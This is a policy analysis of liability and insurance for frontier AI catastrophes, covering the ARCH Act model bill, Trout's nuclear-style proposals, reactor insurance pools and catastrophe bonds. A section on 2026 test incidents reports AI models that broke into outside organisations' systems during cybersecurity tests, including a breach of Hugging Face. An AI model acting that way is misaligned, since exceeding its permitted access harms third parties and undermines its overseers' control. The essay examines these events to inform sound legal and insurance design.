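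The reporting burden is the best-documented cause of delay, because governments identified it themselves and rewrote the HNS Convention to reduce it. But it can't explain the other unsuccessful treaties, which have no levy and require no cargo reports. Even for HNS, the 16 years of delay after the rewrite suggest that reporting was only part of the problem. An AI treaty with a levy on computing power or revenue would also need reports, though from far fewer companies.

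A treaty can take effect without large states if the other states control something the industry needs, such as ports. The CLC took effect without the United States, and HNS will take effect without China. But large states can block a treaty if its terms require their participation. The 1962 convention needed ratification by a country with a nuclear ship, and the Antarctic annex needs every voting state to approve it. The Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur protocol needed 40 ratifications from any of the states that could join, so it took effect without the main exporters of modified crops. The United States, Canada and Argentina have not joined the biosafety treaty it supplements, and Brazil signed the protocol but has not ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database.

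It is harder to tell whether breadth or lack of insurance causes the delay. The Lugano, Basel and Kiev treaties each cover many kinds of business, so no single group of insurers was ready to cover them. Marine insurers already covered most of the ships involved in HNS, but the treaty still took 31 years, which suggests that breadth can delay a treaty even when insurance is available. The nuclear ships convention was narrow and had too little insurance, but there were so few ships to cover that it might have failed even if insurers had offered the full amount.

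## Who would be the liable party for a frontier AI system?

The nuclear treaties identify the liable company by its licence, and the oil treaties by a ship register. Nobody has settled which company would be liable for AI. Suppose an AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out tasks on its own, shuts down a regional power grid, and a dairy farmer loses her milk because her cooling tanks stop. One company trained the model, a software firm used it to build the agent, a maintenance company used the agent on the grid, and a cloud company supplied the computers.

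In the United States, she would normally have to prove that one of these companies was careless. American courts rarely add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, which carry strict liability, according to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024). Courts also typically refuse to hold manufacturers strictly liable for dangerous objects that have left their control. Two proposals would instead make the developer pay without proof of fault.

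### Trout's proposal

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) bases his proposal on nuclear liability law. He argues that developers of frontier models should have limited, strict and exclusive liability to third parties for "Critical AI Occurrences", which are events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. He was an independent researcher at the time and has since joined an AI insurance company.

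Trout suggests several possible criteria for such an event:

- a minimum amount of damage
- particular technical failures
- particular threats, such as chemical or biological ones
- harm to particular people or property, such as critical infrastructure

He does not set a minimum amount or say how many criteria an event must meet. The failure of the farmer's power grid would probably count as harm to critical infrastructure. It is less clear what a developer would owe after a near miss, since few people would have losses to claim.

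In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) limits the proposal to catastrophic accidents that harm people other than the product's buyers. These people did not choose the model, so they cannot punish a careless developer by taking their business elsewhere, as buyers can.

Trout favours strict liability because developers should bear the cost of the catastrophic risks they create, and because those risks are far greater than any the victims impose on others. A developer could still argue that a victim had wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit her own losses.

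He chooses developers because he thinks they can prevent these accidents most cheaply. He cites economic studies finding that a company using a model can do less to prevent harm as the model becomes more autonomous, or as the developer's knowledge advantage grows. In his 2025 paper, he sees a growing consensus for this choice, with a range of caveats, and does not argue for it again.

Trout wants a cap on liability because he expects insurance to be unaffordable without one, and because he thinks AI's benefits to society justify keeping premiums down. He would set the cap well above what developers could pay from their own funds and require them to buy insurance. He gives $200 billion as an example of a level above which raising the cap would probably reduce AI development without making it safer, but he provides no calculation for this figure.

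Exclusive liability, also called legal channeling, makes better use of limited insurance, according to the drafters of the nuclear conventions, and Trout defends it partly on the same grounds. He adds that insurers can face claims over safety advice that turns out badly, and that channeling would remove this reason to withhold advice. He considers channeling so important that he also makes it a condition of his plan for government indemnity in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024).

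### The ARCH Act

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a model bill for American state legislatures. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, declares the development and release of frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity. Developers are strictly liable if a model causes any of the following:

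- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than one billion dollars of property damage within 12 months

Deaths and injuries from all of one developer's models count together over 12 months. If its models caused 60 deaths in March and 45 in November, the families of the March victims would have no claim under the Act until November.

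The liable party is the frontier developer, defined as a company that has carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and develops, maintains or controls a general-purpose model capable of catastrophic harm. A parent company is also liable if it manages the model's development day to day, but a passive investor is not. The rule on parent companies makes it harder to leave liability with a subsidiary that has almost no assets, as tanker owners can with a company that owns a single ship.

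If several developers contributed to one model, the Act makes each of them liable for the whole loss. Victims can collect from whichever developer can pay, and that developer can then recover a share from the others based on how much each contributed. The liable developers can include one whose model another company used for distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's outputs. A developer is not liable if its contribution was too remote to be a legal cause of the harm.

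Everyone else is exempt from liability under the Act. The bill lists companies that deploy a model or build products on it, resellers, cloud companies, suppliers of data and software tools, users and universities. But the Act preserves all other claims, including those for negligence, defective products, fraud and breach of warranty, so an exempt party can still be liable under other laws.

The Act does not cap damages. It caps only the civil penalties that a state's attorney general can seek, at five million dollars per violation, and that cap does not apply if the harm involves critical infrastructure. The Act does not require developers to carry insurance or create a top-up fund.

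The Act also voids any contract term that requires someone other than a frontier developer to cover a developer's liability under the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) accuses developers of using contracts to push liability onto smaller firms that have little ability to test or fix the model, but it gives no examples.

The ban is broader than this purpose requires. Read literally, it would also prohibit liability insurance, because an insurance policy is a contract in which another company promises to cover the developer's liability, and the bill makes no exception for insurers. A court would probably not read the clause that way, but the legislature would do better to add an exception.

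### How far the Act follows the nuclear treaties

The ARCH Act channels strict liability to developers but still allows fault-based claims against everyone else. After the grid failure, the farmer could sue the developer without proving fault and also sue the maintenance company for negligence. In this respect, the Act resembles Austria's nuclear law more than it does the Paris Convention or Trout's proposal.

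Keeping victims' other claims matters more because the Act does not require insurance. If the grid failure cost five billion dollars and the developer had only two billion, victims would recover 40% of their losses from the developer and would have to prove fault to recover the remaining three billion from anyone else.

The Act also rules out the contractual right of recourse that the nuclear treaties allow. A developer could not enforce a contractor's promise to reimburse it, even if the contractor's mistake caused the catastrophe.

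Finally, the Act does not send all claims to one court. It applies if someone in the state suffers harm or if the model was available there, so as worded it could cover a catastrophe on another continent. If several states adopted it, developers could face claims over the same event in each of them.

### Four candidates for the operator

Besides the developer, a treaty could name the company that deploys the model, the computing provider, or whoever holds a copy of the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run or modify the model. The table gives rough judgments of each candidate.

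| Candidate | Control | Knowledge | Ability to pay | Ease of identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Strong until others have the weights | Best on the model | High at the largest companies | Good if it hosts the model |
| Deployer | Strong over what the model can access | Best on how it uses the model | Varies widely | Often good |
| Holder of copied or modified weights | Almost complete over its own copy | Varies | Often low | Often poor |
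| Computing provider | Mostly limited to cutting off service | Usually poor | High at the largest companies | Good for cloud services |

The developer decides how to train and test a model and which safeguards to add. If customers use the model on the developer's servers, the developer can also monitor their use, correct the model or cut off access. It has records that nobody outside the company could search. For example, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, checked more than 141,000 test runs for signs of unexpected internet access, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026).

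Trout asks whether AI developers could survive a bill of 20 billion dollars, roughly the most he thinks insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could, since each has net assets in the hundreds of billions. It is less certain that startups could. Much of their value lies in software and employees, and employees can leave after a disaster. In 2025, Trout put yearly revenue at about 100 million dollars for Cohere and 30 million for Mistral, though he noted that revenue at some other startups was growing very fast.

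The deployer decides what the model can do in a particular setting. The maintenance company could have required a person to approve any command that would shut down the grid, which would probably have cost less than making the model reliable enough not to need approval. This weakens Trout's case for choosing the developer, because the party that can take the cheapest precaution varies with the accident. But deployers range from banks to two-person firms, and if each needed catastrophe insurance, a treaty would lose the advantage of having only a few liable parties.

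A company that holds its own copy of the weights comes closest to a reactor operator's level of control. It can change the model, remove its safeguards and choose who uses it. However, the holder may be anonymous or have no money, and there may be thousands of other copies.

A cloud company can switch off a customer's computers, but it does not normally know what each customer's model is doing. The largest cloud companies are attractive defendants mainly because they are rich. They might be more useful checking insurance, as ports do for tankers, and refusing to run any frontier model without a valid certificate. These checks would not reach developers or weight holders with their own data centres.

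The developer is therefore the best single party to hold liable for a model it hosts itself, but that choice is much harder to defend once other people have the weights.

### The 2026 test incidents

In 2026, several AI models undergoing cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of outside organisations. The contractor Irregular ran some of the tests for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular attributed the breaches involving all four companies to the same issue. The test environment had internet access by mistake, although the models had been told it did not.

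Constantin sees this as a failure to manage a supplier more than a sign of what the models can do. Meta likewise attributed its incident to a misconfiguration by the contractor, according to *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026). Who should pay is still an open question, because the developers had chosen the contractor and could have checked its work. Anthropic had also left out its models' usual cyber safeguards for the tests, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*.

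Neither the developers nor the contractor had complete knowledge. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April, but the company found it only when it reviewed its records in late July, and then told the contractor. OpenAI learned of its incident from the contractor on 29 July.

If the developer were the only party that could be liable, an organisation whose systems a model had entered would not need to work out whether the developer or its contractor had misunderstood the other. The developer would pay and could try to recover the money from the contractor under their contract. The ARCH Act would also let the organisation sue the contractor for negligence, but would not let the developer enforce a contract that required the contractor to reimburse it. The companies have disclosed nothing that suggests harm on the scale the Act requires, so ordinary law would apply.

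In a larger accident of this kind, one contractor's mistake could leave victims with claims against four developers, each with its own liability cap. A treaty would have to specify whether this was one incident or four, and whether a victim of one developer's model could also collect from the other three.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had a separate incident while testing an Anthropic model to which it had deliberately given internet access. According to OpenAI, the institute's staff detected unauthorised activity in their tests of OpenAI's models and contained it within about an hour. It is hard to justify making the developer pay for harm done through a connection that a government chose and supervised. A treaty could let a tester take over liability by written contract, as the receiver of nuclear fuel does, if the tester had insurance or state backing.

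Responsibility is clearest in the July breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because OpenAI had developed the model involved, removed some of its safeguards and run the internal test in which the breach began. A group of state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its documents about the breach. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reports that Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and the contractor did not answer when asked whether any affected organisation was considering legal action.

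### Weights that anyone can download

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot monitor the copies or take them back. Critics of developer liability argue that no company would publish weights if it had to pay for any harm strangers caused with them, and that researchers and small businesses would lose access to useful models. Supporters can reply that the developer chooses whether to publish, and can test the model first and keep the weights private if the results are alarming.

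As a compromise, the ARCH Act makes a developer that releases weights strictly liable for catastrophic harm from any copy or modified version, but only if the harm was reasonably foreseeable and occurred within five years of the release. Victims of a later catastrophe would have to rely on other laws.

The five-year limit gives developers some certainty, but the foreseeability test brings back much of the argument about fault that strict liability is meant to avoid. Van der Merwe and colleagues call foreseeability "a somewhat nebulous and pliable concept", because courts sometimes use it to reject claims that seem unfair to the defendant.

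The Act also has a gap for people who modify a model's weights. A firm might need very little computing power to remove a model's safeguards. If it has never done a training run above the threshold, it is not a frontier developer, and only the original developer is strictly liable. A treaty could close this gap by making anyone who removes safeguards liable for the modified version, alongside the original developer. That would improve incentives, though many of these people could not pay damages.

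The special rule applies only to weights that a developer releases, so the general rule of strict liability would seem to cover stolen weights. A developer could then owe more for weights that were stolen than for weights it gave away. Similarly, under the nuclear treaties, the operator that last held nuclear material normally remains liable after it is stolen. Strict liability gives developers a strong reason to guard their weights, but a time limit would be as reasonable for stolen weights as for published ones.

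### Misuse by criminals

If a terrorist uses a model to help make a biological weapon, the terrorist is more to blame than the developer. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that American courts increasingly excuse a defendant from liability for someone else's misuse only if the misuse was unforeseeable. Developers' warnings about misuse make it harder for them to claim it was unforeseeable. But some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability even when the misuse was foreseeable.

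The ARCH Act does not clearly settle whether a developer is liable when a criminal uses its model to kill people. A developer cannot defend itself by saying that its model acted autonomously, but the bill has no equivalent rule about criminals. The Future of Life Institute uses help with a bioweapon as an example of catastrophic harm, so it evidently intends the Act to apply. A developer could still argue that the criminal, not the model, caused the deaths.

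There are good reasons to make developers pay even when a criminal misuses their model. Criminals can rarely compensate their victims, and developers can make misuse harder. The nuclear treaties also hold the operator liable after a terrorist attack. However, a reactor operator guards a fixed site, whereas a developer has to detect bad intentions among a huge number of ordinary requests. The model may also have provided only a small part of what the criminal needed.

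Trout accepts that insurers find it harder to reduce losses from crime than from accidents, but he would still require the mandatory policies to cover chemical and biological harm. Governments could instead treat misuse as the oil treaties treat sabotage, and pay victims from an international fund.

### Small developers and careless deployers

Strict liability and compulsory insurance could keep small developers out of the market. Trout replies that AI development tends to concentrate in a few large companies regardless of liability. He also suggests that smaller developers could carry less insurance if they do less.

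The ARCH Act exempts small developers through a computing threshold, but a fixed threshold becomes less reliable as training methods improve. If methods became four times as efficient, a developer could use 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model as capable as one that had taken 10²⁶. The new model would be just as dangerous, but its developer would fall outside the Act. Trout's indemnity plan would adjust the threshold for efficiency, based on a government agency's estimates.

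Exclusive liability creates a different problem by barring claims against careless deployers. If the maintenance company ignored the developer's warnings and gave the agent full control of the grid, the farmer could not sue the company, even if the developer had run out of money. Trout answers that more insurance money would be available for the farmer's claim against the developer. The developer could also refuse to serve careless customers, at least while it hosted the model.

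His threshold makes the loss of these claims harder to justify. After an accident too small to count as a Critical AI Occurrence, victims could still sue the maintenance company. If later losses pushed the same accident over a monetary threshold, the victims could lose those claims mid-lawsuit.

A treaty could protect deployers from claims for ordinary negligence but not for recklessness, as the CLC does for charterers and ship managers. The maintenance company would then have a reason to heed the developer's warnings, and most other deployers would not need catastrophe insurance. But the *Erika* case showed that courts can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether a company was reckless, so deployers could not be certain they were protected.

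## Can a frontier AI catastrophe be insured?

Choosing a liable party helps victims only if that party can pay, and the developer in the power grid example could cover only $2 billion of the $5 billion in damage. The nuclear and oil treaties rely on compulsory insurance to cover such shortfalls, but a government can make a company buy insurance only if an insurer is willing to sell it.

Insurers want losses they can estimate, a limit on how much they might have to pay, and customers who won't all claim at once. House fires usually satisfy these conditions. Small, everyday losses from AI satisfy them much better than AI catastrophes do.

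### Can insurers estimate the loss?

No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so insurers have no past payouts from which to calculate a premium. Smaller accidents are a poor substitute, because their frequency reveals little about how bad the worst accident could be. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) compares reported incidents with how much people use AI. From 2023 to 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year while usage grew about 4.5 times each year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. The paper warns that the data are too noisy to support strong conclusions. Incidents also became more serious over a similar period, from a refund policy that an airline's chatbot invented in 2022 to wrongful death suits in 2025.

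The technology also changes while a policy is running. The authors estimate that the length of task AI agents can complete doubles about every four months. By the end of a one-year policy, an insurer could be covering agents that handle tasks eight times as long as when it set the price. Some insurers avoid this by covering only a "declared and scheduled" model, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. A customer that switches to a newer model could lose its cover.

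A short accident record doesn't rule out insurance. American insurers had very little accident data for reactors in the 1970s, as Trout notes in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026). They estimated one serious incident for every 400 years of reactor operation, which turned out to be within the right order of magnitude. The latest government report at the time had estimated one for every 20,000 years.

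Insurers can also test an AI model by paying people to attack it, which is far cheaper than stress-testing a reactor. But these tests are better at showing whether a model will misbehave than how much damage would follow. Risk estimates for reactors stayed useful for much longer than those for AI models, because reactors changed slowly.

### Could the losses be too large, or come all at once?

An insurer can always limit its loss by writing a maximum into the policy, but victims need that maximum to be high enough to compensate them meaningfully. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes that cost less than 50 billion dollars and almost none for larger ones. For comparison, they estimate American losses at about 150 billion dollars from the attacks of 11 September 2001 and 20 trillion dollars from the COVID-19 pandemic.

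Losses that arrive together are a harder problem. Suppose an insurer sells one-million-dollar policies to 1,000 companies, and each company has a 1% chance of a total loss in any year. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects about ten claims a year and will almost never have more than 25. Suppose instead that all 1,000 companies use the same AI model, and the only danger is a flaw in it that would cause every company a total loss at once. The average loss is still ten million dollars a year, but the insurer would typically pay nothing for decades and then owe one billion dollars.

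The real market looks like the second case, because three providers' models account for more than 80% of deployments. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said insurers could absorb a loss of 400 or 500 million dollars from one company. But according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, insurers can't price the risk that a widely used model fails and causes thousands of claims at once.

Insuring only the developers wouldn't remove the problem, because there are too few of them to spread the risk widely and they can fail together. In the 2026 test incidents, a single contractor's mistake led to breaches by models from four developers.

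### How American insurers covered reactors

No insurer wanted to risk hundreds of millions of dollars on a single reactor, so insurers formed national pools. If 50 companies each take 2% of a $500 million policy, the worst accident costs each of them $10 million. In the United States, one pool, American Nuclear Insurers, writes all nuclear liability insurance.

Every other American property and liability policy excludes nuclear accidents, so an insurer in the pool knows how much it could lose and doesn't have to worry about nuclear claims under its ordinary policies. Victims can still claim compensation because the Price-Anderson Act requires reactor owners to provide money in layers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the amounts as of July 2025.

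1. The site's own insurance pays the first 500 million dollars. For a site with one reactor, the average premium in 2025 was about 1.1 million dollars.
2. If the damage is greater, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about 158 million dollars per reactor. This layer can provide about 15 billion dollars.
3. If that may not be enough, the owners can owe a surcharge of up to 5%, or about 7.9 million dollars per reactor. The total then reaches about 16.3 billion dollars.
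4. Congress decides whether to provide more. The Act doesn't specify where the money would come from.

The 95 reactors include a closed one in California that still takes part. The other 94 were still licensed in August 2026, according to Legis1.

If a nuclear accident does $2 billion of damage, the site's insurance pays $500 million and reactor operators split the remaining $1.5 billion, at $15.8 million per reactor. Each operator pays this rate whether or not it caused the accident.

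Owners don't pay into the second layer until an accident happens. They then owe at most 24.7 million dollars per reactor in any year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). At that rate, collecting the full 158 million would take more than six years. The limit protects owners from a sudden large bill but could delay compensation for victims.

No accident has ever drawn on the second layer. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania cost the insurers about 71 million of the 140 million dollars available in the first layer. They paid quickly, advancing living expenses to families who had left their homes.

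A disaster like Fukushima could cause more damage than American reactor owners would have to pay for. The Congressional Research Service calculates that they would owe at most $47.8 billion after a similar accident at three reactors on one site, and it cites media reports that Fukushima caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public.

### Six developers instead of 95 reactors

If six frontier developers had to provide the same 15 billion dollars, each would owe 2.5 billion. That is about 16 times the charge for one reactor, but less than the roughly 3.2 billion that an electricity company with 20 reactors could already owe.

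The largest developers could pay. Anthropic had 131.8 billion dollars in cash and short-term investments on 30 September 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That is more than 50 times its share of the bill and almost nine times the entire second layer of nuclear compensation.

But a company's cash isn't reserved for victims. Anthropic had also committed to about 895 billion dollars of purchases and leases, with 69.8 billion due within 12 months. Cash it holds on the day of an accident could be gone before a court awards damages.

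A smaller developer, such as a startup with yearly revenue of a few hundred million dollars, could hardly pay a $2.5 billion bill. The Price-Anderson Act requires much less insurance for small reactors and exempts them from contributing to the second layer. An AI scheme could charge developers by revenue or computing power, but the largest two or three would then pay most of the bill.

The developers might also have to pay when they could least afford it. If a model caused a catastrophe, customers might stop using other companies' models too, and investors might sell their shares in those companies. The nuclear industry has some of the same problem, as when Japan shut down all its reactors after Fukushima. But electricity companies usually have non-nuclear power plants too, whereas some AI developers sell little except access to their models.

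### What insurers were selling in 2026

The insurer Munich Re offered up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times. That would pay for 1% of the damage from the $5 billion grid failure. A developer can buy policies from several insurers, but ten of this size would cover only a tenth of the damage.

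George Lewin-Smith, the head of Testudo, which sells AI insurance, said the largest developers wanted to buy billions of dollars of cover and could afford it. He said insurance for liabilities on this scale "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He has a reason to emphasize the shortage, but a large customer has described much the same problem.

In the registration statement for its sale of shares, Anthropic warned that after a catastrophic AI incident, "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity or expertise to cover the harm, as quoted in the National Law Review. Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in such documents, and nearly a third of Anthropic's 335 pages concerned risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The warning is therefore weak evidence that a catastrophe is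 likely, but it is consistent with what insurers were offering.

For now, ordinary policies may provide more protection than specialized AI policies. Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk that insurers carry is in policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. After the grid failure, the maintenance company's general liability policy might pay some claims even though its insurer never charged for AI risk.

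AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from standard liability policies, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusion. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One excludes claims over physical injury, advertising and defamation, and another excludes only claims over advertising and defamation.

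By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law. A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion but doesn't require it to, so the total doesn't show how many customers have lost cover. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, called the exclusions a "backward step" and said it would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposed them.

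Excluding nuclear risk from other insurers' policies made it easier to insure because a dedicated pool covered it. Insurers are now writing exclusions for AI, but no one has yet created such a pool.

A disaster could make insurers withdraw much faster. The September 2001 attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, and many then stopped covering terrorism or sharply limited their coverage. Construction projects and airlines whose lenders required insurance came to a halt until the government intervened.

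### The "insurance stack"

Trout and colleagues published their proposal for a larger market in July 2026. Many of the 37 authors work for companies that would benefit from one. Trout and three others work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells services for AI insurance. Others work for the insurers QBE and Generali or the brokers Aon and Tysers. The authors also include employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, as well as academics. Apart from Trout, they don't necessarily agree with everything in the paper.

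They divide the necessary work into eight parts, which they call an insurance stack. In practice, it would work roughly as follows.

1. Insurers share data on accidents and near misses. They also model disasters that could affect many customers at once, such as a failure at a major model provider.
2. The industry agrees on safety standards and on common wording for what a policy covers.
3. Before selling a policy, an insurer checks the customer's safeguards and tests its AI system. It bases the price on the results, on how much the customer uses AI, and on the risk that other customers will claim at the same time.
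4. The insurer repeats the tests while the policy is running. After an accident, it investigates the cause and adds what it learns to the shared data.

Each step makes the others more useful, which is also why the market is slow to develop. An insurer loses an advantage if it gives its data to competitors, and it can wait and use theirs without contributing. The authors think large companies could buy billions of dollars of cover by 2030, but only if insurers cooperate.

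Even that success would leave most catastrophes uncovered. The stack is mainly for companies that build or use products based on other developers' models. The authors recommend that these companies' policies exclude losses caused by a failure at the model provider, because such a failure could affect thousands of customers. If a flaw in the model caused the grid failure, the maintenance company's new AI policy might not pay. For the largest losses, the authors suggest separate arrangements, including a developer-owned insurer, bonds, special liability rules and government support.

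### An insurer owned by the developers

Trout favours a mutual, a nonprofit insurer that its customers own. AI developers would pay it premiums based on how risky their work was and how much of it they did, and it would pay out when one of them caused a catastrophe. He did this research before he joined AIUC.

A mutual would give developers a reason to watch each other, but they would still supply much of the money themselves. If six equal members had to pay a $15 billion claim without outside insurers, each would lose $2.5 billion, just as under the Price-Anderson arrangement. The mutual could buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, but it would then depend on the companies that are now reluctant to cover AI.

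Trout's main precedent is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual owned by American nuclear companies. It mostly covers its owners' own losses, such as the cost of cleaning up a damaged plant. Victims outside the plant rely on the investor-owned insurance pool and the payments from reactor owners. The mutual therefore shows that competitors can jointly insure an expensive risk, but it is weaker evidence that they would jointly insure claims from outside victims.

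Developers might also disagree about whether to join. Google and Microsoft already insure some risks through their own subsidiaries, and a rich company may not want to guarantee a careless competitor's debts. If the safest and richest companies stayed out, premiums would rise for everyone else.

### Selling the risk to investors

Catastrophe bonds could bring in money from outside both the AI and insurance industries. Insurers already use them for hurricanes and earthquakes. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes a version for AI.

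1. A developer sets up a separate company to issue the bond, and investors pay for it.
2. The company keeps the investors' money in safe assets, while the developer pays them a yearly return.
3. If a catastrophe defined in the contract occurs, some or all of the money goes toward compensation.
4. If none occurs before the bond ends, the investors get their money back.

The money is there before the accident, so victims don't depend on whether the developer or an insurer survives it. Investors want a high return in exchange. The proposal assumes that they would lose an average of 2% of their money a year and would demand an extra return of four to six times that amount. If $p$ is the average yearly loss and $m$ is the multiple, the developer pays

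$$r = p + mp$$

With $p$ at 2% and $m$ between 4 and 6, the developer pays 10% to 14% a year. Five developers that each spent ten million dollars a year could support a fund of about 350 to 500 million dollars. The 2% is a guess, and if investors thought the risk was 4%, the same spending would support only about 180 to 250 million dollars.

According to the proposal, the market could grow to between three and five billion dollars within years. The table compares these amounts with other sums that could pay for a catastrophe.

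| Source of money | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Munich Re's largest AI policy | 50 |
| Insurance for one American reactor site | 500 |
| First AI catastrophe bonds, as proposed | 350–500 |
| The same bonds after several years of growth | 3,000–5,000 |
| Payments from all American reactor owners | 15,000 |
| Anthropic's cash and short-term investments | 131,800 |

A $500 million bond would cost $50 million to $70 million a year, whereas $500 million of insurance for a site with one reactor costs about $1.1 million. But large developers could probably afford much bigger bonds. At the same rates, a $15 billion fund shared by five developers would cost each of them $300 million to $420 million a year. Anthropic's revenue was almost $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Finding investors willing to put $15 billion at risk would be harder.

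Ordinary catastrophe bonds appeal to investors partly because hurricanes rarely affect the stock market. An AI catastrophe, however, would probably push down technology shares just as bondholders lost their money. The proposal suggests that investors could protect themselves by betting against those shares, but this would add to their costs.

The contract also has to define which catastrophic event triggers payment. If the bond pays only after a court awards damages, victims may wait years. A bond that pays when an AI system gains access to computers without permission would pay sooner, but it may not cover the accident that happens. It would pay the farmer nothing, for example, because the maintenance company gave its agent permission to control the grid. As a compromise, the bond could pay into a separate account when a specified technical failure occurs, and victims could receive the money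 once a court confirms liability.

Trout and colleagues are cautious about relying on bonds. They estimate that bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber insurance cover, and investors would still need experts to assess each developer.

### Making developers buy insurance

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on AI, has called for compulsory insurance for AI companies, modelled on nuclear power. If a law required 20 billion dollars of cover while insurers offered 50 million per policy, no developer could comply. The government would have to lower the requirement, accept another guarantee or stop the developers from operating.

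The Price-Anderson Act avoids this by requiring owners to buy as much liability insurance as the market offers. An AI law could do the same and raise the amount as insurers gained confidence. The insurance would provide little money at first, so victims would still need a second layer of compensation from developers or the state.

Alternatively, a government could make insurers sell the cover. If developers don't form a mutual, Trout suggests a joint underwriting company, in which insurers share a risk that none of them wants to take alone. He expects higher premiums and more conflict with customers. Insurers would also object to covering a risk they had chosen to avoid, particularly if the government set the price.

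New companies began selling oil spill guarantees after the *Exxon Valdez*, which gives some reason to think that coverage for a frontier AI catastrophe could emerge too. But those guarantees covered far smaller sums, and insurers had decades of experience with spills.

### What a cap and exclusive liability would change

A cap on the developer's liability would do little for insurers, because their policies already have limits. Under a policy with a $50 million limit, the insurer owes at most $50 million, whether the law caps the developer's liability at $20 billion or doesn't cap it at all. The cap matters mainly to the developer's shareholders and to victims.

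A cap is more useful to insurers when the law requires insurance up to that cap, because they then know the largest policy anyone will need and can plan how to share it. They also have to trust courts to respect the limit, and the Spanish judgment against the *Prestige*'s insurer gave them reason to doubt that courts will. This doesn't settle whether a cap makes developers less careful or who should pay for losses beyond all the insurance.

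Exclusive liability could do more, for the same reason as in the nuclear treaties. Suppose an insurer would otherwise sell a $50 million policy to each of the four companies involved in the grid failure. If only the developer could be liable, the insurer could sell it a single $200 million policy without increasing its own maximum loss. The United States gets much the same benefit for reactors through economic channeling, so a treaty could achieve this without barring claims against the other companies.

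Strict liability would also make some claims easier to predict, since insurers wouldn't have to guess whether a court would find the developer careless. But insurers would have to pay in more cases, so they would charge more. Under any of these rules, they still wouldn't know how likely a catastrophe is, and they would have no more capital than before.

Even under exclusive liability, thousands of businesses could still claim on their own insurance for stock spoiled and sales lost in the grid failure. Insurers could exclude losses caused by AI, as they do for nuclear accidents. If they did so before a dedicated AI pool existed, the farmer could lose the insurance on her milk and still have no reliable fund to claim from.

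## Does a cap on liability make developers less careful?

In the earlier valve example, a cap on the operator's liability made a worthwhile safety test unprofitable. A cap could do the same to an AI developer's precautions, but even without a cap, a developer can't lose more than it owns. A company that can't pay the full damages it owes is judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed how this weakens the incentive to take care. Someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm behaves as if the harm were only $30,000.

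### One precaution under five rules

Suppose a developer's model has a 1% chance of causing a $200 billion loss this year. Spending $600 million on security and testing would cut the chance to 0.5%. That reduces the expected loss by $1 billion, so the precaution is worth its cost. But if the developer can lose only $50 billion, the precaution saves it 0.5% of that, or $250 million, so the developer doesn't spend the money.

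More generally, let $H$ be the harm, $A$ the most the developer can lose, $c$ the cost of the precaution, and $p_0$ and $p_1$ the chance of an accident without and with it. A developer that considers only its own expected costs takes the precaution if

$$(p_0 - p_1) \times \min(A, H) > c$$

The developer may also release models it shouldn't. Without the precaution, the expected harm is $2 billion, but the developer expects to pay only $500 million. So it would release a model that earned it $1 billion, even if the model had no other benefits.

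Now suppose the law requires $150 billion of insurance. If the insurer bases its price on the risk, it charges about $1.5 billion without the precaution and $750 million with it. The precaution then saves the developer $750 million in premiums and $250 million in its own expected losses, so the developer spends the $600 million. If the insurer charges a flat price, the precaution saves only the $250 million, and the developer doesn't take it.

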